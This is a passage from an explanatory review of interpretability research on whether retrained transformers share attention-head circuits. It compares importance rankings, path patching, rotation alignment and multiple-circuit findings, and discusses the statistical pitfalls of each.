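Wang and colleagues judge this similarity by eye, from plots that can distort distances. In run 1, about 95% of the variation in susceptibilities lies along a single direction in which all the heads change together. Much of the resemblance between plots may therefore come from which tokens the whole network favours or suppresses, not from how the heads differ in function.

The second direction is more informative about individual heads, although it accounts for only 2.6% of the variation in run 1. It separates the previous-token and current-token heads from the rest of the first layer, and the induction heads from the rest of the second. The same pattern appears in the other three runs, regardless of how the heads are numbered. This is good evidence that the four models share a circuit, but it doesn't rank the heads by importance. Since the earlier study identified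 the heads, patching them on repeated random tokens would show whether the single induction head in run 2 scores higher than either of the two in run 1.

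## What does agreement or disagreement between rankings say about shared circuits?

The agreement or disagreement between two models' importance rankings is not enough on its own to establish whether the models share a circuit, even after a researcher has matched their heads and corrected for noise. An importance score measures how much a head matters for one output on one set of prompts. A circuit also includes what each head computes and which other heads it interacts with, and a ranking contains no information about either.

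### What makes two circuits the same?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes five ways parts of two models might correspond. Each requires a different measurement.

| Kind of correspondence | What the models have in common | Measures that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads in each model do the same job | Functional tests such as the induction score, and matching heads by what they do |
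| Positional | The job happens at the same depth, in absolute or relative terms | Layer totals, index-level agreement |
| Developmental | The job appears at the same point in training | Curves of a head's score over training |
| Relational | The heads have the same connections to other heads | Patching along the path between two heads |
| Configurational | The heads occupy the same region of weight space, or have the same geometry | Similarity of weights after aligning the coordinates |

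Index-level agreement between independently initialised models can test only positional correspondence, because the layer number is the only part of a head's label that is comparable between them. Measuring agreement between matched heads involves two separate tests. Pairing the heads tests functional correspondence, or configurational correspondence if the pairing uses weights. Correlating their importance scores then tests whether counterparts matter equally, which is not one of the listed kinds of correspondence, since two models could have perfectly matching heads and rely on them to very different degrees. No rank correlation tests relational correspondence.

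Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum standard for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other four kinds of correspondence strengthen the case. Induction heads do well because they correspond functionally, developmentally, relationally and in relative position. In these terms, his own study of previous-token heads found strong developmental correspondence and weaker positional correspondence, but didn't test function.

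### When rankings agree but circuits differ

A shared depth pattern can produce an expected index-level correlation of 0.76 even if the heads do different things. Comparing matched heads within layers removes this problem, but two equally important heads can still have different roles.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and every model got at least 98% right. They then swapped the two numbers to make corrupted prompts and patched in each head's clean output at the last position. The highest recovery score for any head was 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.23 in Llama-3-8B, so the top heads in these two models are about equally important by this measure.

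To see what the heads contribute, Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual stream separated "yes" prompts from "no" prompts along the top two directions only after the top head's layer, so this head seems to create the signal. In Llama-3-8B, the separation was already visible two layers before the top head's layer, so the top head seems to pass on or amplify a signal that other components created.

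This evidence is incomplete because a signal can be present in the residual stream without showing up in the two directions of greatest variation. A linear classifier trained on the full vectors would be a better check. Bhardia and colleagues also conclude that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B both spread the task over many heads. Their patching scores support this for Gemma, whose top three heads scored 0.083, 0.070 and 0.068, but not for Llama, whose top head scored 2.6 times as high as the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The study shows that heads with similar scores can play different roles, but not how often this happens between retrained copies of one model, because the models it compares come from different families with different training data.

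Toy models allow a more complete description of what varies between training runs. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering five objects. They described a family of solutions based on representations, which are ways of writing a group's elements as matrices. They reported that every network used some members of this family, but that which ones it used and the order in which it learned them were arbitrary. Two components from different runs could therefore have similar ablation effects while using different representations.

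Later researchers disagreed about the algorithm itself. Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed similar networks and described a mechanism built on subgroups instead. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, then offered an account meant to reconcile the two. So even in networks with a single hidden layer, judgments about whether two runs share an algorithm have depended partly on which researchers' description is used.

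Rankings can also agree because the same kinds of components matter for almost every task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then tested every task with each circuit ablated. With one attribution method, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

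MLPs account for much of this overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and only three of them were heads. One of the three attended mostly to the first token, while the other two attended to tokens relevant to the task. A comparison restricted to heads may therefore be less affected by this overlap, but a researcher can check by also ranking model B's heads on an unrelated task. If model A's fox-and-owl ranking matches B's subject–verb agreement ranking as closely as it matches B's fox-and-owl ranking, the match between the fox-and-owl rankings isn't evidence of a shared pattern-continuing circuit.

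### When rankings differ but the algorithm stays the same

Two models can rank their heads differently and still share a circuit, because a different head can do the same job in each model. In a model with eight heads, if the top and bottom heads swap scores, Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings is −0.17, even if the new top head does exactly what the old one did.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) observed such handovers within single training runs. They extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which continues sequences such as the days of the week, lost that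 behaviour near the end of training, just as a head six layers later showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks barely changed.

To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they divided the IOI circuit into three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads, detect that one of the names has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-movers away from the repeated name.
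3. Name-mover heads raise the logit of the other name, and copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated one.

For each step they used path patching, which changes one component's output only where it feeds into a chosen later component. They then calculated how much of the step depends on the heads with the expected role:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the role's heads along this path}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could act along this path}}$$

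This share doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered or how many of them divide the role. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. It didn't shift dramatically when individual heads gained or lost their roles during training.

The shares are probably somewhat too high because of how Tigges and colleagues selected heads. At each checkpoint, they counted a head towards a role only if it passed a functional test and ablating it lowered the logit difference, so they left out heads with the right behaviour but no helpful effect. The results still show that the model always had effective heads for each role.

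Most of this evidence comes from checkpoints of single runs. The comparison between model sizes is more relevant to independent training because those models started from separate weights and have different numbers of layers and heads. The circuit's final two steps appeared at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The first step varied slightly, since Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. However, all the models belong to one family and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

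### One computation, divided among heads in different ways

When a role moves from one head to another, each role still has a recognisable head. In other cases, two models can perform the same computation even though no head in one has a counterpart in the other.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper listed on the ICML conference website, studies this in transformers for which the correct computation is known. Several independent hidden processes generate the training sequences, and the model tracks each one in its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. Separate subspaces don't require separate heads, because the task only determines the total that the heads must contribute to each subspace. A head can specialise in one process, share the tracking of one process with other heads, or contribute to several. Which arrangement appears depends on the processes, the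 number of heads, and how training unfolds.

A simplified calculation shows why matching can fail. For one subspace, write the total influence of position $j$ on position $i$ as

$$T_{ij} = \sum_h s_h A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

where $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight and $s_h$ is how strongly the head writes to that subspace. Suppose model A has one head that divides its attention equally between two earlier positions and writes with strength 1. Model B has two heads, one for each position, which write with strength 0.5. In both models, each position has a total influence of 0.5, so the layer's output is the same. Yet neither of B's heads has A's attention pattern, and patching either one restores information from only one of the two positions.

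Each of B's two heads carries information that the other doesn't, so they aren't duplicates. A functional test that looks for A's pattern would miss both. The paper proposes recovering the shared computation from the heads' joint contribution, using a measure called effective subspace attention that combines attention patterns with what the heads write. Using it on an ordinary language model would be much harder, because nobody knows in advance which subspaces to look at.

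### The same computation in different coordinates

One model's residual stream might also be a rotated version of another's. Such a rotation doesn't change any patching scores, but it can make matching heads by their weights or outputs unreliable.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) claims that retrained transformers differ mainly by such a rotation. The paper has one author, an independent researcher, and names no journal or conference. It compares nine training runs of Pythia-70M and several tiny models, with two layers of four heads, that read sequences of brackets. A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia run reconstructed most of the other runs' internal activations worse than a constant would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between two runs at a given layer, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

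Those percentages are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem, because the autoencoders in the bracket models also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation that aligns the main directions of variation could therefore give good reconstruction even if the two models had different features. McCann also ran a more demanding test, which measured whether the same autoencoder feature responds to the same inputs in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, which suggests that rotation explains some of the difference between the models but leaves much of it unexplained.

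Another result seems to conflict with the main claim. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia run, the best-matching features had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in most layers before any rotation. If the runs differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among several thousand candidates would typically score below 0.2. Both findings could be correct if something else made the autoencoders alike, such as identical initial weights, but someone should check this before relying on the rotation account.

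### Can one model contain several circuits for the same task?

Asking whether two models have the same circuit assumes that each model has only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue against this assumption. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that can perform a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On IOI, the two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and each got every answer right, but they shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the two sets combined.

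This overlap is about twice what would be expected by chance, even though the search penalized overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues call it close to chance, but their figures imply about 32,500 possible connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. In 20 searches without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in every circuit, whereas 20 random sets of the same size would almost certainly have none in common. Together, the 20 circuits used 6,560 different connections, compared with about 15,000 for random sets. These baselines treat all connections as equally likely. So the circuits vary a great deal but repeatedly use a limited part of the model.

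How much circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when the search rewarded correct answers, and 0.34 when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the multiple circuits arise because many different subsets of connections can add up to nearly the same total when each connection contributes only a little to the output. The answer stays correct as long as the total is large enough. Suppose five heads add 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the logit difference, and a circuit is adequate if it adds at least 1.5. The first and last heads form one adequate circuit, and the second and fourth form another, each adding 1.6 with no heads in common.

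Like ACDC's visiting order, this ambiguity affects circuit searches but not single-head patching. Single-head patching ranks the five heads the same way whichever circuit a search returns.

A circuit that gives the right answers may also work differently from the full model. On its own, the three-connection path from Chen, Jin and colleagues' removal test answers 86.7% of the IOI prompts correctly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) had already found that the attention head on this path mainly lowers the logits of words that appeared earlier in the text. With the rest of the model switched off, the head might favour "Mary" because "John" appears twice and is suppressed more. If this guess is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, unlike the name-movers.

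Li and Subramani, by contrast, found that mostly the same heads and MLPs recur from one example of a task to the next. In five of the six tasks, all but Boolean logic, ablating these recurring components clearly hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. However, with the first attribution method, the components that appeared in *every* example covered only 38.5% of an average example's circuit.

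The two papers don't really contradict each other. Chen, Jin and colleagues look for subsets of components that can do the task alone, and there may be many. Li and Subramani score each component's influence in the intact model, and those scores can be fairly consistent even if many subsets can do the task. An importance ranking is closer to Li and Subramani's kind of evidence.

### Stronger tests of a shared circuit

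A better test of whether two heads have the same role is to compare their scores on several pairs of prompts. For example, a previous-token head scores high when the prompts swap "red" and "blue" but near zero when they swap "fox" and "owl". A head in the second model that scores 0.80 on both swaps may have the same rank in a one-task ranking, but it has a different role. A prediction that two heads will have similar scores on each swap is often easier to disprove than a prediction that the overall rankings will correlate.

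Researchers usually accept a weaker standard and assign a head a role if removing it harms the behaviour, its output encodes the relevant information, and restoring that output repairs the harm. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tests whether meeting these conditions justifies a stronger claim about the head's role and reports that a head can meet all three and still fail a test of transfer.

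Testing the connections between heads is a stricter check for a shared circuit than testing each head's role. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head should affect the answer mainly by changing the induction head's keys. If patching the previous-token head gives a recovery score of 0.80, patching it only along that path should give nearly the same score. A head that has the same total effect but influences the output through a different path belongs to a different circuit.

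Using path patching, Bhardia and colleagues found a similar arrangement of attention heads in models of different sizes. In Qwen2.5-3B, one head in layer 20 feeds the two most important heads in layer 24, with scores of 0.15 and 0.10. In Qwen3-1.7B, one head in layer 15 feeds the two most important heads in layer 17, with scores of 0.25 and 0.15. The layers and head numbers differ, but the arrangement is the same and the ratio between the two scores is roughly the same. Bhardia and colleagues say that all the Qwen models they tested share this structure, but the evidence is weaker for the larger ones. The strongest connection they list for Qwen3-4B scored only 0.02.

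The most demanding test is to predict the results of interventions in one model from those in another. McCann tried this with five bracket models that shared fixed input and output weights but had separately trained weights in between. McCann aligned four of the models with the fifth, the reference, by comparing weights, then used the effects of ablating the reference's ten components (eight heads and two MLPs) to predict the effects in the other four. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52, far below McCann's preset threshold of 0.99. Three of the four models nevertheless had almost exactly the same outputs as the reference.

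This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of causal scores in retrained transformers, but the correlations are hard to interpret. With only ten components, correlations between unrelated models would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and all four comparisons use the same reference model. One head in that model had a far larger ablation effect than several of the others, so the correlation may depend heavily on whether the alignment found that head's counterpart. Matching by weights is also risky because two of the reference model's heads did almost nothing but had weights about as large as those of the working heads, so they could easily have influenced the pairing. The modest correlations could reflect different circuits, poor matching or both.

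Predictions can also fail for whole groups of heads. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, ranked the heads that retrieve facts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight tasks based on company filings. Within each model, ablating the top heads for one task tended to damage the other tasks too. But the tasks whose top heads did the most damage when ablated were not consistently the same across models.

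A correlation is a lenient way to judge such predictions, because it ignores the size of the effects. An alternative is to ask how much better the other model's scores predict each head's effect than the average for its layer does:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y}_{\text{layer}})^2}$$

Here $y_k$ is a head's score in model B, $\hat{y}_k$ is its counterpart's score in model A, and $\bar{y}_{\text{layer}}$ is the average score in that layer of B. Suppose one layer of B has scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the matched heads in A have 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. The correlation is 0.99 and the skill is 0.95. If all of A's scores were twice as large, the correlation would still be 0.99, but the skill would fall to −0.12, so A's scores would predict B's worse than the layer average does. Because skill is measured against the layer average, a shared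 depth pattern can't raise it, and it is high only when matched heads have similar scores.
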